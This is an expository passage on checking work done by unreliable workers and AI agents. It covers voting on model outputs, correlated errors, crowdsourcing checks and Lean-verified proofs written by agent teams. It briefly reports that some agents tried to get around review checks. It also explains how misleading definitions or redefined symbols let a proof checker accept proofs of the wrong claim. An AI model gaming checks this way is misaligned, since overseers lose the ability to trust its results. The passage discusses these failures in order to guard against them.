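The reliability of this rule is easy to work out when there are two possible answers and each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$ contains some number $w$ of wrong votes and $w + k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by $k$, with probability $(1-p)^{w+k}p^w$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $w$ is. Every sequence has a partner of this kind, so the rule picks the right answer with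 probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Because $w$ drops out of the ratio, a score of 10 to 7 is as strong evidence as a score of 3 to 0.

When each vote is 99% accurate, every additional vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of a right answer by 99. With a lead of three, about one step in 970,000 gets a wrong answer, so the chance of completing a million steps without an error is about 36%. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%, while the average number of votes per step rises only from 3.1 to 4.1. A task 99 times as long would need a lead one vote larger to keep the same chance of finishing without an error.

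The cost depends heavily on how good each vote is. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error, the formula gives these figures:

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

If each vote is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. When each vote is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right answer only 23% of the time.

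### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to get a language model through more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier experiments, advanced models asked for a whole solution at once usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

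In this experiment, each call to OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini handled a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a complete strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. So the researchers had supplied the division, the specifications and the method in advance. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the system in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as executing a known plan.

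At each step the researchers collected answers until one led by three votes. Two answers counted as the same only if they matched exactly. Before the count, a program discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens (the words and word fragments that models produce), broke the required format, or gave a position that didn't contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. The researchers discarded malformed answers instead of repairing them because they suspected that a model that got the format wrong was also confused about the puzzle. Long answers were also less reliable, with an error rate of around 1 in 10 above about 700 tokens, compared with around 1 in 1,000 for short answers. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often with lenient filtering, and stricter filtering removed some of these double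 errors.

Three votes per step come to about 3.1 million model calls. The few steps that needed more votes added almost nothing to the cost. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by comparing price and accuracy, and estimated that it would save thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Larger pieces would have cost more, because two answers covering many moves agree only if every move matches. By the paper's formula, with 99% accuracy and the same required lead, giving each call 100 moves would multiply the cost by 2.7, and 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 23,000.

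Such tiny pieces suit this puzzle because the next worker needs to know only the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy. The players in Ought's relay had no such summary to hand over. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but they withheld such tools to study the model. One step needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the sample wrong answers, the model put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was 2, because it had read the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end. A program that checked whether moves were legal would have rejected those answers.

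### When the votes share a mistake

The voting formula assumes that $p$ is the same at every step and that an error in one vote doesn't make an error in another more likely. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is reassuring but weak evidence. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, independent errors would coincide on only $10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.01$ steps on average, so the test could detect widespread correlation. But it could easily miss a difficult step that occurs once in 100,000, and one such step can ruin the whole chain.

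The same rule failed on a much shorter puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of $n$ pieces change places along a row by sliding and jumping. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with $n = 11$, which takes 143 moves, in 16% with $n = 12$, and in none with $n = 13$, which takes 195. The model was almost always right at most positions, but in the larger puzzles it was wrong more than half the time at a few of them, and taking more votes there made the wrong answer more likely to win.

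Pushkin and Abbé gave the model more context when its votes disagreed. It then worked out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before, and the vote on the current move used these longer answers. This raised the success rate with $n = 13$ from zero to 76%. They also found that the difficult positions differed from one model to another, and suggest that combining models could help.

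On questions that test knowledge, however, different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A supervisor who replaces weak voters with strong ones may therefore get more accurate votes that are less independent.

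Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of voting. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* tested three models on prediction markets, where they had to decide how events that people had bet on turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority would be right with probability

$$0.82^3 + 3 \times 0.82^2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.91.$$

But *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that combining the models added only about one percentage point. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the shortfall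 may come from weaker models outvoting the best one.

People's errors may overlap less than language models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. For the medicine labels, adding a program or a Portuguese speaker as a checker would probably help more than adding a third language model, even if the model were more accurate on its own.

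### Using disagreement to find errors

Although agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, disagreement can still show the supervisor where to look. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how surprising a second model found the answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the second model assigns probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_T$ to the tokens of the first model's answer, the measure is

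$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t\right).$$

If a second model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to the two tokens of an answer, its perplexity on that answer is $1/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.02} = 10$. If it assigned both tokens a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, and the second model only has to read the answer, which takes less compute than generating one.

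One way to judge such a measure is by how often it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the second model's surprise achieved 73% and the first model's own uncertainty 59%. Surprise did better because it can flag mistakes the first model made confidently, which the first model's uncertainty misses. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct worked little better than chance. On school mathematics problems, having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers achieved 90%, compared with 62% for surprise, but took more computation.

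On the exam questions, the second model didn't have to be stronger than the first. A model of similar size from a different family often worked as well as a stronger one. On trivia questions, it helped if the second model knew more. The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge. In one trivia test with two models of nearly equal accuracy, surprise scored 42%, which is worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana used only small open models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, so surprise may be a weaker signal among the best models.

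The wholesaler could first send the pharmacist the labels on which the models disagree. (If the piece were a long argument, the models might disagree about only one step, which a judge could look for without reading everything.) The pharmacist should also read a random sample of the labels on which the models agree, because comparing the models can't reveal errors they share.

### Checking the work of strangers

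Crowdsourcing researchers had to design checks that were reliable even though individual workers were not. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) connected a word processor to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where strangers do small tasks for pay, so that a writer could have text shortened or proofread. When these workers take on a whole editing job, some do as little as possible and others change far more than the writer wanted.

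The solution was a sequence called *Find-Fix-Verify*. In the first stage, several workers independently mark passages that need attention, and the system keeps those that more than one worker marked. Other workers then each propose a revision of one passage, and a third group votes on the proposals and removes bad ones. Separating the stages prevents a lazy worker from correcting only the easiest mistake and stops anyone from approving their own revision. However, a mistake that nobody marks in the first stage never reaches the other two. According to a university course summary, *Reflection on “Soylent”*, the proofreading tool caught 67% of errors.

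A common way to measure such workers is to plant questions with known answers among the real ones. For the medicine labels, some of the planted items must be faulty, because when only 2% of labels are faulty, a checker who approves everything without reading is right 98% of the time. With ten planted labels, half of them faulty, that checker would get only five right. Requiring all ten correct would be too strict, because a checker who is 90% accurate would pass only 35% of the time. If the supervisor requires at least eight, the 90% accurate checker passes 93% of the time, and someone who guesses passes 5% of the time.

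A supervisor can also estimate an AI checker's catch rate by planting faults. A checker that finds 45 of 50 planted faults has an estimated catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

Even without known answers, a supervisor can estimate reliability from how often workers agree. Ana, Bruno and Carla each judge the same few thousand labels as good or faulty. If Ana is right with probability $a$, Bruno with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Write $m_{ab}$ for twice this rate minus one, which equals $(2a-1)(2b-1)$. Each pair of workers gives one such equation, and if all three do better than guessing, the equations have the solution

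$$2a - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{ab}\,m_{ac}}{m_{bc}}},$$

and similarly for the others. If Ana and Bruno agree on 86% of labels, Ana and Carla on 68%, and Bruno and Carla on 66%, then $2a - 1 = \sqrt{0.72 \times 0.36 / 0.32} = 0.9$, so Ana is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for Bruno and 70% for Carla.

The method gives badly wrong estimates when workers make the same errors. Suppose instead that Bruno copies all his answers from Carla, who is still right 70% of the time. They always agree with each other, and each agrees with Ana on 68% of labels. The formula now rates Bruno and Carla as perfect and Ana as 68% accurate, so a supervisor who trusted it would dismiss the best of the three. Planted questions would reveal the mistake, because Bruno and Carla would get about 30% of them wrong.

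## Machine-checked proofs written by many contributors

Voting, planted questions and reliability estimates all help a supervisor cope with checkers that make mistakes. Mathematicians can also write a proof in enough detail for a program to check every step. They do this with software called a *proof assistant*. Most recent projects, including the Riemann proof, use one called Lean. A small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects proofs. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a stranger or a language model wrote the proof.

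### How the kernel checks a proof

Programming languages sort values into *types*. The number 7 has the type "natural number", the word "Adams" has the type "text", and a strict language rejects a program that divides "Adams" by 2. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

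Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, give a small example: if a natural number $x$ is less than 2, then $x + 3$ is less than 5. One way to write it in Lean is

```
theorem small (x : Nat) (h : x < 2) : x + 3 < 5 :=
  Nat.add_lt_add_right h 3
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof comes after it. In the statement, `h` stands for a proof that $x < 2$. `Nat.add_lt_add_right`, a lemma from Lean's library, takes a proof that one number is less than another, along with a third number, and returns a proof that the inequality still holds after adding the third number to both sides. Here it returns a proof that $x + 3 < 2 + 3$. The kernel calculates that $2 + 3$ is 5, checks that the types match, and accepts the proof. If the author had typed 4 instead of 3, the term would have proved that $x + 4 < 6$, and the kernel would have rejected it because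 that is true but isn't the statement.

In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If one contributor proves A and another proves "if A then B", applying the second proof to the first gives a proof of B. This is the composition rule, and Lean's kernel checks each use of it. Unlike the finance director, a supervisor who uses Lean doesn't have to judge whether the pieces add up to the goal, because the kernel also checks the proof that the lemmas imply the theorem. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, and they rely on the kernel having no bugs.

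A contributor who has no proof yet can write the word `sorry` in its place. Lean then gives a warning but lets other proofs use the statement as if it were true. Contributors can therefore build on unfinished work, but Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof of any statement, including $0 = 1$. The gap is also easy to overlook, because a theorem that uses a lemma ending in `sorry` can look complete in its own text. Rammal and colleagues therefore wrote a program that records which results each result relies on and traces gaps through the whole network. Lean can also list every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, directly or through other results.

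### Blueprints

To divide a long proof among many people, a project's maintainers write a *blueprint* that breaks the proof into lemmas, states each one, and graphs their dependencies. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) describes the result as a "web of sorries" that contributors then fill separately. Blueprints can be long. The one mathematicians have been using for the first phase of a human-led formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 86 pages, according to Anthropic.

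With a blueprint, one person can prove the main theorem from a lemma while another is still working on the lemma, because the main proof needs only the lemma's statement. De Prony's calculators, by contrast, could not begin a sheet until someone had worked out its top line. The maintainers don't have to know the contributors, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof from anyone.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was an early test of this way of working. Volunteers formalised a theorem by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, finishing in July 2022 after about eighteen months. Tan notes that even stating the theorem in Lean was difficult, because the definitions were new. Extra volunteers are of limited help until somebody has written that statement.

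### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, set out to answer a question about *magmas* that was easy to state but far too large for its participants to answer by hand. A magma is a set with an operation, written $\diamond$, that combines any two elements of the set into one element of the set. The whole numbers with addition form a magma. So do the three moves of rock-paper-scissors, if combining two different moves gives the winner and combining a move with itself gives that move.

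A *law* is an equation that holds for all elements. The commutative law, $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$, uses the operation twice, and the associative law, $x \diamond (y \diamond z) = (x \diamond y) \diamond z$, uses it four times. There are 4,694 different laws that use it at most four times. The participants wanted to know, for each ordered pair of these laws, whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes $4{,}694 \times 4{,}693 = 22{,}028{,}942$ questions.

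Rock-paper-scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. If combining two moves gives the winner, the order of the two moves doesn't matter, so the operation is commutative. But the grouping of three moves does matter. Combining rock with paper gives paper, and combining that with scissors gives scissors. If paper and scissors are combined first, the result is scissors, and combining rock with that gives rock.

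Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that participants divided the work by developing different techniques, each of which settled a different part of the list. Some searched through small multiplication tables by brute force. Others tried operations of the form $x \diamond y = ax + by$, or built infinite magmas one entry at a time. To prove the true implications, they used automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs without human guidance.

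A single result could settle many questions. A magma that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications at once. Proofs could also be combined: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C without a separate proof. This helped most with the 1,496 laws that hold only in a magma with a single element. One of them is $x = y \diamond z$, which makes every element equal to every product and therefore to every other element. These laws all imply one another, which accounts for $1{,}496 \times 1{,}495 = 2{,}236{,}520$ implications. Proving that each law implies the next, and that the last implies the first, establishes them all with only 1,496 proofs. Over the whole project, participants needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications.

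In earlier online mathematics collaborations, known as Polymath projects, human moderators reviewed the contributions and fitted them together. Moderators could not have done this for 22 million statements, so the participants put every contribution into a shared repository as Lean code. Vampire, one of the automated provers, produced proofs in its own format, as Tan mentions, and participants translated them into Lean. The search programs did not have to be reliable, because a bug in Vampire or in a home-made one could waste time but could not put a false answer into the results unless Lean's kernel also failed.

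By 14 April 2025, the participants had proved or refuted every implication in Lean. About 37% of the implications are true. Automated methods refuted most of the false ones, but about two dozen each needed a specially designed construction. The hardest refutation, showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines by several contributors. Participants also studied which implications hold for finite magmas, and settled all but one and its mirror image.

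Lean could check only what somebody had stated in it. If a participant had mistyped a law, the kernel would have accepted correct proofs about the wrong law. Lean also could not confirm patterns that the participants had observed but not proved. For example, every finite magma they found that obeys law 1485 has either $n^2$ or $2n^2$ elements for some whole number $n$, but they don't know whether this is always so. They had also hoped to turn their data into a benchmark for automated provers, but left this undone because they lacked the expertise to meet the field's standards.

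### Prove2Me and the Sensitivity Conjecture

The Equational Theories Project divides easily because most of its questions have short, unrelated answers. A deep theorem is harder to divide because its proof needs many layers of lemmas, and nobody knows all of them at the start. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform designed for such theorems, where people's AI agents (language models that work through long tasks with tools) state and prove lemmas. The paper's running example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019.

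Huang's theorem is about an $n$-dimensional cube whose corners are labelled with strings of $n$ zeros and ones. Two corners are neighbours if their labels differ in exactly one place. In any set containing more than half of the corners, at least one corner has $\sqrt{n}$ or more neighbours in the set. An ordinary cube has eight corners, and $\sqrt{3}$ is about 1.7, so any five corners include one with at least two neighbours among the five. Exactly half is not enough, because the ordinary cube's four corners with an even number of ones in their labels have no neighbours among themselves.

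Work on the platform begins when somebody submits the theorem, stated in Lean and ending in `sorry`, with a description in words. The server accepts the statement if it compiles, which shows that it is well formed but not that it is true. After that, nobody can edit it. Proofs go into separate files, and one statement can have several proofs.

An agent can then submit a *proof-sketch*. This is a proof with no gaps of its own that imports other statements from the platform, including statements that nobody has proved yet. The sketch for Huang's theorem relies on a table of numbers $A_n$, with one row and one column for each corner of the cube. An entry is 1 or $-1$ if the two corners are neighbours and 0 if they are not. A symmetric table with $N$ rows has $N$ *eigenvalues*, which describe how much it stretches space in certain directions. The sketch imports three main lemmas:

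- Half of the eigenvalues of $A_n$ are $\sqrt{n}$, and the other half are $-\sqrt{n}$.
- If one keeps only $m$ of the $N$ rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller table is at least the $(N - m + 1)$th largest eigenvalue of the original. This follows from Cauchy's interlace theorem.
- Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of the table for the chosen corners.

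The cube has $N = 2^n$ corners. Keep $m = 2^{n-1} + 1$ of them, so that $N - m + 1 = 2^{n-1}$. Write $\Delta$ for the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has, $\mu_1$ for the largest eigenvalue of the smaller table, and $\lambda_i$ for the $i$th largest eigenvalue of $A_n$. Then

$$\Delta \ge \mu_1 \ge \lambda_{2^{n-1}} = \sqrt{n}.$$

Whoever writes the sketch doesn't need to know why any of the lemmas is true. The sketch also imports a small fourth lemma, which connects the entries of $A_n$ with the edges of the cube. The kernel confirms that the theorem holds if the imported statements do, and each unproved lemma becomes a separate problem on the platform. Another agent can work on Cauchy's theorem without downloading anything about cubes. It submits a file containing a term called `solution`, and the server checks that the term's type exactly matches the statement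 and that the file contains no `sorry` or new assumptions. Once every imported lemma has a proof, the platform automatically marks Huang's theorem as proved.

An agent can also prove that a statement is false. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent submitted a sketch that imported a lemma called `gotsman_linial`, and a second agent disproved the lemma, which lacked a condition for a boundary case. The first agent then submitted a corrected version, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which completed that branch of the proof.

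The kernel correctly accepted the first sketch, because the theorem did follow from the lemma. Anything follows from a false statement, so a worker could reduce the hardest problem on the platform to a false lemma in a few lines. The platform would never mark the problem as proved, because the lemma has no proof, but other agents might spend days looking for one.

The episode also shows why nobody may edit a statement. If the first agent could have edited `gotsman_linial` in place to correct it, every sketch that imported it would have depended on a different assumption from the one the kernel had checked. Because statements are permanent, the correction needed a new name, and the old sketches keep their original meaning.

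Proof sketches can be circular, like the two programs in Rushby's counterexample that each wait for the other. One agent might prove lemma A from lemma B while another proves B from A, and both sketches would be valid. But a statement counts as proved only when everything it imports has a proof, so two lemmas that depended only on each other would stay open indefinitely.

Agents can waste work even when every lemma is true. If three of them state the same lemma in slightly different forms, proving one form doesn't prove the others. The person who starts a project, whom the platform calls its captain, therefore lists *milestones*, which are the main lemmas in the source's own words, each linked to one official Lean version. People audit the milestones, the definitions and the final goal. Agents can freely add other lemmas, which nobody has to audit because a badly stated one either has no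 proof or doesn't help to prove anything on the audited list.

### A textbook in one week

Human projects have roughly worked by putting the whole blueprint into a set of shared files and having each contributor replace one `sorry` after another. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this fails with large numbers of agents. When somebody changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed and the statement is the same. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with one another.

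A team at Meta met both problems when it had AI agents formalise a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues report in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) that about 30,000 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced some 130,000 lines of Lean in a week and proved all 340 of the results and definitions chosen as targets. The cost was roughly estimated at \$100,000, or \$300 per target, because the logs don't show how much of the input would have qualified for the provider's discount on repeated text. Without the discount, the cost would have been \$430,000.

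The agents worked like programmers on a large shared project. Sketcher agents translated a chapter's definitions and theorem statements into Lean, leaving out the proofs. Prover agents then took one theorem each. Every agent worked on its own copy of the files and submitted its changes as a *pull request*, a proposal that others review before it enters the shared version. Two other agents reviewed each request, one comparing the statements with the textbook and the other checking the quality of the code. Either could approve the request, ask for changes or reject it. An approved request entered the shared version only if it didn't conflict with other changes and the whole project still compiled. Each request could go through up to ten rounds of review before the system dropped it.

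Checking took much less compute than writing. Reviewers made up nearly half of the agent runs but used only about 6% of the tokens, partly because few requests were longer than a couple of hundred lines.

Merging was the bottleneck. The system merged one request at a time, because each merge changed the files against which it had to test the next request. Over the week it merged about 3,500 requests, or one every three minutes. If each merge takes three minutes, only twenty requests can be merged per hour, however many agents are writing proofs. Adding agents made the problem worse. Requests waited so long that the shared files had changed by the time their turn came, and the agents had to revise them and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed a description of the problem, and the system launched more agents to deal with it, whose requests joined the same queue. Nearly 600 approved requests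 were never merged.

The other difficulties came from definitions that the pieces shared. Agents working on three different chapters each defined the same kind of partition. Other agents noticed and wrote a shared definition to replace all three, but for a while all four were in use. A worse case was the Bender–Knuth involution, an operation on tables of numbers that the textbook takes five pages to define. Agents wrote two versions of it for two different theorems, and both were wrong in different ways. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to be true of the wrong versions, and the kernel accepted the proofs. When a lemma was false, they recorded counterexamples and moved on, and none of them traced the problem to the definition. Each agent had a narrow task, and reviewers discouraged changes to code that already worked. The researchers stopped the run several times to have fresh agents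 write a full report on what was blocking each remaining target.

Gloeckle and colleagues concluded that a graph of dependencies between tasks would have saved much work, since thousands of runs ended with the agent reporting that something else had to be done first. Rammal and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first system, built a system with such a graph. A planning agent reads the textbook and records which results rely on which, and workers receive a task only when everything it depends on is finished. After a failed attempt, another agent writes down the lessons for the next worker. The system also merges requests in batches. It produced more than 45,000 Lean declarations (such as definitions and theorems) from 26 textbooks, totaling about 500,000 lines. Some agents tried to get around the checks, which led to a contest between workers and reviewers. Three language models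 graded how faithfully each target followed its textbook, so that part of the evaluation depends on checkers that often make the same errors.

Prove2Me has no merge queue. Its server compiles each proof against only the statements of the lemmas it imports, so a new proof of one lemma never requires recompiling another. Its largest reported project in this comparison, a textbook on bandit algorithms, was 151,000 lines long. Six agents wrote it in thirteen days on two subscriptions that together cost \$400 a month. These figures are hard to compare with the Meta team's because the agents were newer and stronger models, the books differ in difficulty, and a flat subscription price is a poor measure of computing cost. Chen and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of the models.

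### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest project on Prove2Me so far aimed to formalise Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic first had its Claude agents attempt this without the platform. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by the Columbia University group that helped to build the platform, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the lines in the final proof, not counting automatically generated ones, come from these failed attempts.

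The successful run began on 7 August 2026, with dozens of agents working in parallel. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the other mathematics. The agents used the platform's dependency graph to choose what to do next, and they could search descriptions of existing lemmas before stating new ones.

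The main branches of the graph follow Wiles's argument. A counterexample to Fermat's claim would produce a certain curve. One branch shows that this curve would have to correspond to a *modular form*, a highly symmetric kind of function, and another shows that the form would belong to a family known to be empty. The agents proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the evening of the eleventh day they proved the last open lemma, and within a minute the platform had marked two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem itself as proved.

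Because a false lemma can take up so much effort, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These checks were not always right. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma based on an argument, but another calculated the case that the first had only argued about and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. A mistake in review could waste time, but the kernel would still keep a false lemma out of the final result.

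The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them. The proof files also contain roughly 533,000 smaller lemmas, and the whole comes to about 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files also appear word for word in another file, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This repetition came from letting each agent work alone, since an agent that needs a small fact can prove it again more quickly than it can find out whether another agent already has.

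When the platform marked the theorem as proved, it had checked the pieces only one at a time, each against unproved copies of the statements it imported. The agents told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 pieces outside the platform. This check matched each proof to its statement, confirmed that it relied only on its declared lemmas and Lean's three standard axioms, and looked for circular dependencies. A day later the team compiled everything as a single project, so that each proof used the actual lemmas instead of copies of their statements. Two outside tools then examined the released files. The first, comparator, confirmed that the final statement matches a reference version and reran the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The second, a separately written kernel called nanoda,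 also accepted the proof.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads the human project to formalise the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that he compiled the code himself and ran comparator on it, using a machine to which Anthropic gave him access. Both steps succeeded. He counted over 13.4 million lines, which took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. He also noticed that the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and that the proof for smaller ones comes from an earlier formalisation by other mathematicians.

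So an outsider has confirmed that the proof exists, is about as long as Anthropic says, and passes the proof checker. Compiling the code can't show how long the agents took, how much computing they used or how little people helped them, so the only source for these is Anthropic. Anyone can likewise compile the Meta team's textbook, because its code is public, but the cost is the team's own estimate. The researchers themselves read only a selection of the statements, and they acknowledge that some of the others may not match the book.

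Buzzard thinks that the Fermat result adds almost nothing to what is known about the theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure was correct. He values it as evidence that AI systems can formalise thousands of pages of research literature in days, and he told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough to build on. Tan disagrees. He describes AI-written proofs as "write-only", with disorganised code and definitions that nobody else would choose, and says that their developers care only that the theorem is true. He also criticises a project that used AI to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem and other foundations of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its developers wanted a library that others could extend, and their workflow included a search for definitions and lemmas shared by different parts. Tan argues that coordinating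 agents in this way can't produce such a library.

Buzzard and Tan are partly judging different things. The Fermat proof has many layers, and each was sound enough to build the next on, which supports Buzzard. But Claude, in its own assessment, agrees with much of Tan's complaint. Many of the famous theorems in the proof appear only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, so a mathematician who needed the general version of Mazur's or Ribet's theorem would still have to formalise it.

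## How a checked proof can still prove the wrong thing

After Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the supervisor still has to trust the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms, the kernel itself, and the *build*, the software that turns source files into something the kernel can check and then reports the result. Any of these can be wrong even if every proof in the project passes.

| Trusted part | Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
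|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | It omits a condition or asserts something easier | It differs from the original claim when someone compares them | Have people read the main statements before work starts |
| Definitions | A familiar name stands for something unfamiliar | A known example fails, or an easy lemma resists proof | Test examples and translate the definitions back into ordinary mathematics |
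| Axioms | The proof assumes what it should prove | An unexpected name appears in Lean's list of axioms | Permit only the standard axioms |
| Build | The software wrongly reports success | The proof fails when someone rechecks it elsewhere | Rebuild it and compare the result with a trusted statement |
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid proof | A second kernel rejects the proof | Run separately written kernels and keep them up to date |

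### A library with the wrong primes

Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library in which `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3". In Lean it might look like this:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := Nat.Prime p ∧ p > 3

theorem mod_six (p : Nat) (h : IsPrime p) :
    p % 6 = 1 ∨ p % 6 = 5
```

The theorem is that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and this is correct. A number that leaves 0, 2 or 4 is even, and one that leaves 3 is divisible by 3, so a prime greater than 3 can't leave any of those. But a reader who assumes that `IsPrime` means "prime" will wrongly conclude that the theorem also holds for 2 and 3.

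The definition weakens theorems about all primes. For example, "No prime is a perfect square" would no longer cover 2 and 3. Lean would reject any other proof that applies the weaker theorem to 2, because that step requires a proof of `IsPrime 2`, which doesn't exist. But a mathematician working on paper could apply the theorem to 2 without being warned.

This definition of `IsPrime` makes claims that primes exist stronger, and sometimes false. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The smallest number that satisfies `IsPrime` is 5, so 4, 6 and 8 are not sums of two such numbers. An AI agent could therefore "disprove" the conjecture in a few lines, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. Most people would spot this mistake because they know that 4 is 2 + 2, but they would be much less likely to spot a similar one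 in a definition that only specialists use.

No even number satisfies `IsPrime`, so Lean would accept a proof that every even `IsPrime` number equals 1,000. Such a theorem is *vacuous*, which means that nothing satisfies its assumptions. A supervisor can guard against this by asking for an example that satisfies the assumptions.

### How much of a proof people have to read

A wrong definition causes this problem only if the final statement depends on it. If the goal uses the ordinary definition of a prime and an agent introduces the wrong `IsPrime` partway through the proof, the kernel will still require a proof that covers 2 and 3. People therefore don't have to read the 29,511 theorems behind the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to know what it proves. As Guu points out, the statement involves only positive integers, addition, equality and powers, which a reader can inspect quickly.

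Even these symbols can mislead, because earlier code can change what they mean. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of conversations among Lean users, Jireh Loreaux posted a joke proof of the theorem. A few lines above the statement, he had defined powers so that any number raised to any power equals 1. The claim that $x^n + y^n \ne z^n$ then becomes $1 + 1 \ne 1$. Loreaux's point was that such a line could be hidden anywhere in 500 files of code.

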